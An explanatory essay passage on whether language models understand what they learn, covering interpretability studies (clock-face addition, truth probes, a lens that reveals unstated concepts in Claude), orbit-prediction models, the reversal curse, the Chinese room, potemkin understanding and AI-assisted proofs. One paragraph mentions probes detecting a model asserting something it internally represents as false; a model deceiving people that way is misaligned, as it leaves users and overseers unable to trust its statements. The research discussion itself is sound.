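Two o'clock scores 1, since the difference is zero. Three o'clock is 30 degrees away and scores 0.87, which is close to 1. With 113 numbers on the dial, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network makes the right answer stand out more by using several dials at once, each with a different spacing between consecutive numbers. If a second dial moves 150 degrees for each hour, three o'clock scores −0.87 on it. When the network adds the two scores, two o'clock gets 2, three o'clock gets 0, and no wrong answer gets more than 1.

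The researchers confirmed this by removing parts of the calculation. The network could no longer add when they removed the dials, but it did slightly better on new sums when they removed everything else, because that took out the remaining memorised answers. The network had built the procedure gradually while still relying on memorised answers, so the change was less sudden than the test scores suggested. The training also penalised large weights, which favours one compact procedure over thousands of stored answers.

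This clearly refutes the idea that a system trained to predict the next token can only memorise or count. But the network was tiny, and its one task had a neat mathematical solution. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that small changes to such a network can make it learn a different procedure for the same sums.

Ordinary language models seem to add using a messier mixture of methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), found that three medium-sized models represent numbers on a kind of spiral, which combines dials with a straight number line, and that this representation affects their answers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that language models also rely on many rough rules, such as one that favours answers within a certain range. Several of these rules together can often produce the right answer, but they are less reliable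 on unfamiliar sums than a procedure that always works.

### True and false statements

Representing whether a statement is true would help a model judge its sources. Researchers have looked for this representation in the form of a truth direction. The numbers a model computes at one layer can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. A truth direction is a line through this space along which true statements consistently lie further than false ones.

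Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), looked for a direction in the internal activity of Llama models that separates true statements from false ones. They used simple statements, such as that a certain city is in a certain country. A probe trained on statements about one subject often worked on statements about another, such as the meanings of Spanish words. When they shifted the activity along this direction, the model became more likely to call a false statement true, and shifting it the other way made the model more likely to call a true statement false. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe alone, because the direction carried over to new subjects and changed the output.

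Earlier truth probes often failed, though, when *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) tested them on negated statements. A probe trained only on positive statements can succeed by checking whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, and it will then be wrong about "Paris is not in France". *Truth Is Universal* (2024) found that these failures occur because such a probe mixes two directions in the model, one for truth in general and another that reverses when the statement contains "not".

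Even a good truth probe detects what the model treats as true, which may be false. Slocum and colleagues planted falsehoods, and their general probe classified most of them as true. A probe can still be useful when a model's words conflict with its internal activity. Sutradhar and Roger cite work in which probes detected a model asserting something it represented internally as false.

### Words that a model is ready to say

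A probe finds only what researchers train it to look for. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which can also reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. (Sutradhar and Roger used it to look for signs of falsehood.)

The lens starts with the activity at a middle layer. Researchers calculate how a tiny change there would alter the activity at the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average this over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

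J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in middle activity)

The result, J, is a table with one number for each pairing of a number in the middle layer's activity with a number in the final activity. To read the middle layer's activity, researchers multiply it by J and pass the result to the model's last step, which normally turns final activity into scores for words. This gives a ranked list of the words that the activity tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging across prompts is important because a change in any one prompt may favour a word for reasons specific to that prompt.

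When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the model's middle layers. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant" and left the rest of the activity alone. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried this on 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step, swapping in a random alternative each time. The answer changed to match the swap 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

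A further test suggests that the model first represents the spider and then uses it to find the number of legs. Another possible explanation is that the pattern for "ant" contains a little of the pattern for "6". Similarly, "Paris" might be little more than "France" plus "capital city", so the model could answer a question about capitals just by adding two associations. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. If swapping in "ant" had worked by introducing the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth in the network. Instead, the "ant" swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier.

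The lens also shows the steps of arithmetic in order. When Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 comes to the top of the list first, then 42, then the answer, 49.

If the model has a single concept of France, one swap should change its answers to different questions about France. The researchers swapped France for China and asked about the capital, the language and the continent, and the model gave the answers for China each time. They tested 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the lens doesn't find the representation that the model uses for small numbers. This is good evidence that the model uses some concepts for several tasks, but even the stronger swap failed in about half the trials, so the lens leaves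 much unexplained.

Another experiment shows why a failed edit is also hard to interpret. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French". Asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The model must have had other information about the language that the swap didn't change. A critic who had tested only the continuation might have concluded that the model didn't use the concept at all.

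An experiment with the lens also supports the case against relying on probes. The researchers used a standard method, not the lens, to find the average pattern for each unstated concept. They then split each pattern into a part that the lens could put into words and a remainder. The remainder held at least 85 per cent of the pattern's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on only 28 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the much smaller part in words did so on 61 per cent. A probe can therefore detect a concept from activity that has little influence on the answer.

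Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) responded to the work at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of them, Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He was persuaded that models have something like a working memory for intermediate steps. He argues that we should expect this, since many parts of a network have to use a concept like basketball, and it is efficient for the concept to take the same form for all of them.

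Nanda and two colleagues also repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swaps between languages worked. On questions that needed an intermediate step, the swaps had some effect, but swapping the answer directly always worked better, so he couldn't rule out that the model was just adding associations. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed. He thinks this might be because his team made mistakes or because the model is weaker.

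The lens can detect only concepts that match a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Nanda expects it to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, and would use it more to suggest explanations than to confirm them.

### Orbits without gravity

A physicist who can predict where a planet will be tomorrow may or may not know about gravity. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses and used this to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force, which also applies to falling apples and the tides:

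F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The force depends on the two masses and on the square of the distance between them, and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of simulated planets and tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. The model predicted orbits well, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a few examples of the force on a planet at each point. A model that was already using Newton's law should need only a few examples to predict the rest accurately, but this one predicted the forces badly. When the researchers looked for the formula that best fitted its predictions, the result was nonsensical and differed for each sample of solar systems.

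Their reasoning is that a few examples never settle how a learner should go on, so the way it does go on shows what it was already disposed to assume. They call this disposition its inductive bias. A simple case is a walk along a line. A model sees a series of steps, such as "left, right", and the researchers want to know whether it keeps track of the position. They invent a rule that gives each position a 0 or a 1 at random, fine-tune the model on a few examples, and look at its predictions for other walks. They repeat this with many invented rules and calculate two scores:

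respects position = how often two walks to the same place get the same prediction

distinguishes position = how often two walks to different places get different predictions

Models have to do well on both measures, because one that always predicts 1 gets a perfect score on the first and zero on the second. Unlike with a probe, researchers don't need to guess how the model stores the position. Models with better scores were also easier to fine-tune for other tasks that depended on the same facts.

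The result shows that excellent predictions don't guarantee that a model has found the law behind its data. But Kepler would have failed the test too, even though he had learned something real about the planets, because the task required only the concept of an ellipse.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to specific design choices in the orbit model. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and it started training with no information that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001. It had only partly learned this by the end of training. It represented the points on a circular orbit as four fuzzy clouds instead of a circle. A model that represents distances this poorly is unlikely to discover a law that depends on them.

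They gave their own models ordinary numbers instead of tokens, and added noise to the training data so that small errors wouldn't build up. The models then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get from Kepler to Newton, the researchers limited how far back a model could look. A planet's next position depends on its last two positions and on gravity:

next position ≈ current position + last step + acceleration × (time between positions)²

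A model that sees hundreds of past positions in an orbit can predict the next one by fitting an ellipse to them. With only the last few positions, it sees too little of the curve to do this, so it needs the acceleration, which gravity determines. Models restricted in this way developed internal representations of the gravitational force.

Nobody gave these models the law, but the researchers knew which restriction would help because they already knew Newton's mechanics. Scientists looking for an unknown law wouldn't have this advantage. Finding a force inside a model also doesn't show that the model can use it in a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

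It is debatable how far this result applies to large language models. The orbit model was trained only on coordinates and for a single task, for which an ellipse was enough. A language model is trained on textbooks that state Newton's law and apply it to cannonballs and satellites. The more tasks depend on a concept, the more a model gains from representing it once and using it for all of them, and Claude's answers about France suggest that this sometimes happens. So the orbit model's failure doesn't show that language models lack concepts.

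The result does undermine the popular argument that a model couldn't predict text so well without understanding the world the text describes. A language model could recite Newton's law perfectly and still use some rough rule when estimating a force. One way to check would be to give it a few examples from an unfamiliar solar system and see how it extends them. Vafa and colleagues designed their test to allow this, since the examples can go in a prompt instead of fine-tuning data.

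### Facts in separate documents

A good reader also combines facts from different places. When a model does this with its training documents, without any of them in its prompt, researchers call it out-of-context reasoning. The experiment in which models linked aliases to famous people through separate definitions and questions is an example.

Treutlein and colleagues gave a more striking example in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and an unnamed one, identified only by a code number. Suppose separate documents put the unnamed city about 1,050 kilometres from Madrid, about 880 from Berlin, and about 1,100 from Rome. Each distance alone fits every point on a circle, but the three circles meet only near Paris. After training on many such distances, the model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions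 about it, such as which country it was in, without writing out any reasoning.

They got similar results on other tasks. A model trained on individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and one trained on the inputs and outputs of an unknown function could write down its definition. The method was unreliable, particularly with smaller models and more complicated problems, but it sometimes worked better than putting the same examples in a prompt.

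*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that in many of the published cases, fine-tuning had roughly the effect of adding one fixed pattern to the model's activity, whatever the question. If the pattern for Paris improves the model's predictions of distances, gradient descent will strengthen it, and the model will then also name Paris and talk about France. This suggests that the model doesn't have to compare the distances when someone asks the question. But the explanation works only if the model already has a representation of Paris that connects its location with its name and country, so it supports the view that the model has the concept.

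The best-known failure is that models which learn a fact in one direction often can't recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models could complete the sentence when it began with his name, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give his name than a random one. GPT-4 showed the same asymmetry with facts it had learned in ordinary training. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time.

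The training loss helps to explain this, because a sentence that begins with the composer trains only the probability of the title given the name. By Bayes' rule, a higher probability of the title given the name should also raise the probability of the name given the title:

p(name | title) = p(title | name) × p(name) / p(title)

But a language model doesn't calculate one of these from the other. It gets each from its weights, and training can change one without changing the other. People also find it easier to recall things in the order they learned them, which is why the alphabet is hard to say backwards. But someone who had just learned who composed a piece could usually name the piece if asked what that composer wrote.

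Models can reverse a sentence when it is in the prompt, so the failure lies in how training stores the fact. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models usually drew reversals and other simple inferences more flexibly from a prompt than from fine-tuning. The difference shrank when the researchers had a model write out such inferences and added them to the fine-tuning data. Deductive closure training and SEAL use the same remedy. It works, but someone has to set it up, and it makes up for the missing connection by training on both directions of the fact.

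*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) proposes a deeper cause: a transformer may represent the same person differently as the subject and as the object of a sentence, so training on one doesn't update the other. A network with a different training target could answer in both directions, but only in small experiments. If this account is right, the models lacked the kind of representation found for the Golden Gate Bridge, where one pattern stands for a thing however the text presents it.

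Combining two new facts is harder than reversing one. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025) trained models on pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as who someone's spouse is and where the spouse was born. The models did no better than chance when asked where the first person's spouse was born, unless they could write out the intermediate step. They succeeded when both facts appeared in the same document, and sometimes when one was a real fact from their original training.

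Recent models do much better with facts they learned in pretraining, as in the question about the animal that spins webs. Nanda notes that the leading models can now do two or three steps of arithmetic without writing them down. Models probably do better with pretraining facts because they have learned them more thoroughly. Pretraining presents a familiar fact in hundreds of wordings and from both directions.

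This affects how well a model could reconcile its sources during training. Suppose one document says that a bridge opened in 1895 and another says that its designer was born in 1890. To notice the conflict, a reader has to know who designed the bridge and compare the dates. A current model should have little trouble doing this if both documents are in the prompt. But if the documents appear months apart in training, the model may learn both dates and give each one when asked, and the contradiction may go unnoticed until someone asks how old the designer was when the bridge opened.

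## Would any of this amount to understanding?

On several philosophical accounts, language models understand some of what they have learned, because they can use it to reach correct conclusions in unfamiliar cases. But they do this unevenly. And according to two well-known arguments, a program, or a system trained only on text, could not understand anything. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" on the question.

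### Knowing a fact and understanding it

Someone can know that a long steel bridge has gaps in its deck, and even that the gaps are there because of hot weather, without understanding why the bridge needs them. Someone who understands knows that steel expands as it warms, so a 100-metre deck grows by about 5 centimetres when the temperature rises by 40°C. They can also work out that a deck twice as long needs twice the room, and that railway tracks may buckle in a heatwave.

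Philosophers usually describe the difference in terms of connections. Jonathan Kvanvig, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), holds that understanding a subject means grasping "explanatory and conceptual connections" between pieces of information about it. Stephen Grimm takes the connections to be ways things in the world depend on one another, and holds that grasping them partly means being able to anticipate how one thing would change if another were different. Catherine Elgin helped revive interest in the topic in the 1990s by arguing that science and art often aim more at understanding than at knowledge.

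Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) breaks understanding down into abilities. Someone who understands why something is so can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and draw the right conclusion from the reasons. They can also do these things in a similar case where the reasons are slightly different. This account is the most useful for assessing models because researchers can test each ability separately.

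Understanding also comes in degrees. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around it understands orbits well enough for a classroom, but not for a university seminar. In *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, Wei (2026) builds a logic with numbered levels of understanding. The lowest level requires one explanation, and everyday understanding also requires a second explanation of why the first one works. In the bridge example, expansion explains the gaps, and the damage that an expanding deck would do without them explains why expansion matters.

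None of these abilities depends on a feeling. The philosopher Henk de Regt argued that feeling you understand something is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it, and conspiracy theorists often feel they understand things they don't. Some philosophers think grasping a connection requires consciousness, but researchers can test what a model can do without settling whether it experiences anything.

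### Learning it from someone else

A pretrained model learns only from what people wrote. If nobody could gain understanding from someone else's word, such a model couldn't understand anything, but people also wouldn't understand most of what they think they understand from books.

One difficulty is that a person can learn something from others without understanding it. Wei mentions a child who learns from an adult that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child knows why the fire happened but can't explain how wiring starts one. In a similar example about morality from Hills, a woman who enjoys meat believes a trustworthy friend who tells her that eating it is wrong. She may now know that it is wrong, but she can't say why, and she would have to ask her friend whether eating fish is wrong too. Hills concludes that testimony is a good way to pass on moral knowledge but not moral understanding.

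An electrician who heard the same sentence about the wiring would understand the fire immediately, because electricians already know that a loose connection can get hot enough to ignite nearby material. The sentence would supply one missing fact, and the electrician would relate it to that knowledge. Teachers rely on students to do the same, and they set exercises because students who can repeat an explanation often can't use it yet.

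So a person or a model can gain understanding from testimony, but only by doing some of the reasoning themselves. Learning about steel from text doesn't rule out a model's understanding bridges. A fluent explanation isn't enough to show that it understands them, since it may have read that explanation many times. How it handles a bridge that nobody has described is better evidence.

### The Chinese room

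The philosopher John Searle rejected this kind of evidence in *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980). He argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer running the right program literally understands.

Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching one set of characters with another by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word. A computer does the same thing when it runs a program, he argues, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

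The argument has three premises. Programs handle symbols only by their form, understanding requires grasping what symbols mean, and handling symbols by their form is never enough to give them meaning. The story of the room is meant to support the third premise, and it doesn't depend on how good the answers are. Searle accepts that machines can think. He regards the brain as a machine, and thinks another machine could understand if it had "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains".

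Searle's best-known critics reply that he is only one part of the system. He does the job of a computer's processor, and nobody claims that the processor understands Chinese. Perhaps the whole room does, including the rules and the stored writing. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand. But his critics can say that he would be running a second system in his head without access to what it understands. He might give excellent advice in Chinese about a bridge and be unable to say in English what the question was.

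This reply seems right, but it shows only that Searle's ignorance doesn't settle whether the system understands. What the rules do may also matter. They could be an enormous list of questions with an answer beside each, like a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. Or they could track the bridge's length and temperature and calculate the gap from them. Searle's argument treats the two systems alike, because both only manipulate symbols. On Grimm's and Hills's accounts, the second system has an important part of understanding that the first lacks.

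Searle would still ask what makes any of the symbols in the second system be about steel.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a narrower argument, about training on text alone. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They define meaning as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as the relation between expressions in a language and what speakers want to communicate by using them. On this definition, understanding an expression means working out what the speaker wanted to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so the paper concludes that a system could not learn this relation from any amount of text.

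To illustrate this, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and messaging each other by underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place.

The octopus does well at small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus replies, "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said similar things. A finds the reply meaningful, but only because A supplies the meaning. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. GPT-2, an early language model, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller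 gave it a similar plea.

Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument by itself, since the web contains plenty of such advice. But they also argue that a system without meaning would eventually fail, because people always have new things to say and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. They overlook that it could learn a procedure instead. The small network that learned to add on a clock face, for example, handled sums it had never seen.

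The argument is also narrower than its reputation suggests. Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings, and they accept that photographs or records of people interacting could supply some of what text leaves out. They think a model trained on Java code, with no data on what programs do when they run, could not learn to run one. But they agree that it might learn some of this from tests in the code that pair inputs with outputs, if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. Many of today's assistants have trained on images, and on programming tasks where a computer ran their code and rewarded them if it worked. So even if Bender and Koller are right about training on form alone, their argument doesn't rule out understanding in these systems.

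Whether a system that really has only text can understand depends on the kind of understanding in question. The octopus could never pick a coconut out of a pile of objects. But if the cable had carried a library of engineering textbooks, the octopus might learn that the length of a catapult's arm affects its throw, and predict what would happen if A used a heavier coconut. It would then grasp how some things depend on others without being able to identify any of them. People understand black holes they will never see, but they can build on their experience of falling and of light, and the octopus would have no comparable experience.

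Translation shows how hard it is to judge from performance whether a system understands. In 2020, researchers were training translation systems on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested that such a success could instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

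### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz address the question by examining the model's internal workings. They start from the idea that understanding means seeing connections, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding by what each connects.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which the same thing can appear. The main evidence offered for it in AI models is Claude 3 Sonnet's representation of the Golden Gate Bridge, which responded to both text and pictures. One objection is that a real concept can be applied wrongly, whereas a pattern of activity just occurs. One answer is that training selects patterns for what they contribute to prediction, as evolution selected hearts for pumping blood. A pattern selected for tracking the bridge would then be making an error when it responds to something else.

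State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball. It can also involve tracking a changing situation, as the Othello network did. When a version of the network was trained on championship games, its predictions depended on squares far from the next move, even though those squares didn't affect whether the move was legal. Expert players also consider the whole board. But in the last few moves of a game, the network seemed to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules were then good enough.

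Principled understanding connects many facts under one rule, and the evidence for it comes from the network that learned modular addition. Beckmann and Queloz say this network functionally meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding. That seems too generous, because the network meets only part of Hills's standard. It can draw the right conclusion in new cases, but it can't explain a sum or follow anyone else's explanation of one.

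The network's rule was also fixed when training ended. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallised understanding, and contrast it with fluid understanding, which means finding a new rule on the spot. They judged models weak at fluid understanding, citing the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. That judgement is out of date for the original puzzles, because the ARC Prize Foundation verified in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on them.

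Their main reservation, which has held up better, is that a model usually performs a task through a "motley mix" of mechanisms working in parallel rather than a single one. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is around 92, another finds that it ends in 95, and a third finds that its last digit is 5. To name Michael Jordan's sport, the model combines a pathway that favours all sports with another that favours basketball and suppresses the alternatives. Some of these mechanisms embody a principle and others are crude shortcuts, and no overall control determines which ones the model relies on.

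A bad mechanism can therefore override a good one. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to its content can outweigh the circuit. A model is less likely to accept an argument that some apples are institutions than one that all apples are fruits, even when both are valid. People make the same mistake, which psychologists call belief bias.

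Beckmann and Queloz think that people differ from models in being able to override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain a lot. Science shows that people can do this, but they often don't. The historians trusted a website's references, and the participants rated repeated falsehoods as truer though they knew better. Still, a model's right answer is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because it doesn't reveal which mechanism produced the answer.

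### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Exams have this problem too. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a short exam works for people because they misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

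They state this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct one. A set of questions S is a keystone if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*

for every interpretation f that a person might have. In other words, nobody who answers the keystone questions correctly misunderstands the concept. A model might answer them all correctly and still misunderstand it, if models can go wrong in ways that people don't. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors with their fronts.

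They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using definitions as the keystones. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, the researchers asked the model to use the concept. It failed 40 per cent of the time when producing an example, 40 per cent when editing one, and about 27 per cent when judging whether something was an example. (The paper reports the last figure as 0.55, because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.) GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

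The models also contradicted themselves. The researchers asked each one for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether the answer was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, but o3-mini, which was trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2 per cent of the time. However, o3-mini did no better than average on another test, which asked models to grade their own answers to new questions.

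The study is weakest on whether people do the same. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they report no human scores on the same tasks. People certainly can define a concept correctly and misapply it, so a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding in them too. Many physics students can state Newton's third law, that two objects push on each other with equal force, and then say that a truck hits a small car harder than the car hits the truck.

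The rhyming example seems stranger than the students' mistake. A student who gets the truck question wrong usually has a different idea about force and would defend the answer. Few people would explain rhyme correctly, fail to produce one, and then notice the failure unaided, unless they were in a hurry. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so such failures are probably less common now. Repeating the study with current models and a group of students would show how much of the gap between defining a concept and using it is peculiar to machines.

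### New mathematics

Proving something that nobody has proved before is a good test of the claim that models only repeat what they have read. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and a public website records which are still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he hadn't known about, so this was a useful literature search rather than a set of new proofs.

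Later cases are harder to dismiss. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved another Erdős problem more or less on their own. Nobody had found the same result in print, though similar results had been proved by similar methods. AI companies have since reported many more new results, some with computer-checked proofs.

Such a proof shows that the system didn't just look up the answer. The system may only have recombined known methods, but most human proofs do that too. The difficulty is choosing which of a vast number of combinations to try, and it is hard to see how a system could choose well without some grasp of which results depend on which. Finding such a proof is also an unusually demanding version of Hills's test of drawing conclusions in new cases. The evidence of understanding would be stronger with a record of the system's failures, because when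 a system makes thousands of attempts and keeps the one that passes a check, part of its success comes from the check.

None of this shows how well a system reads its sources, since a reader can check a proof without trusting its author. A system that is better at judging claims also isn't always better at judging sources. In the tests with 132 news sites, GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at moving towards true claims but slightly worse at favouring reliable sites.

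### Whether understanding requires weighing sources

A reader can understand a subject without weighing sources. An engineer, for example, can come to understand bridges thoroughly from one good textbook without ever doubting it. But a reader who can't weigh sources depends on someone else to pick the textbook, as models depend on the engineers who filter their training text.

If the textbook is bad, the answer depends on whether understanding has to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* discusses this question at length. The model that learned to bake cakes at 450°F used that temperature in many related tasks, so its false belief had many connections. If the connections have to hold in the world, as Grimm thinks, the model didn't understand baking. Elgin allows that some falsehoods contribute to understanding, such as treating a gas as if its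 molecules took up no space, but the false baking temperature doesn't help anyone see how real cakes behave.

A harder case is a reader whose source is right by luck. Kvanvig imagines someone who learns from a book how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America, and can answer every question about it correctly. If the book was accurate by pure chance, the reader doesn't know these things, but Kvanvig thinks the reader still understands them. Grimm (2006) disagrees in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, arguing that luck can undermine understanding just as it undermines knowledge. But even on Grimm's view, the reader seems to need a source that is right for good reasons, which a child with an excellent teacher has without having assessed the teacher.

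Judging a source well, however, means understanding how its claims depend on the facts. Someone reading a restaurant lobby's report that higher wages destroy jobs should ask whether the lobby would have reported the same thing if higher wages didn't destroy jobs. If so, the report is no evidence either way, and its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1. A model could understand this about a lobby but not about a local newspaper, just as a person might understand bridges but not engines.

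Having this understanding is also different from using it. In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 could spot the impossible wastewater figure when asked to review it, but didn't use this ability in conversation. Philosophers call a settled habit of using such abilities an intellectual virtue, or an "excellence of the mind" in Linda Zagzebski's phrase. People, too, can have the understanding without the habit. For example, the historians who stayed on the lobbying group's page knew that organisations misrepresent themselves.
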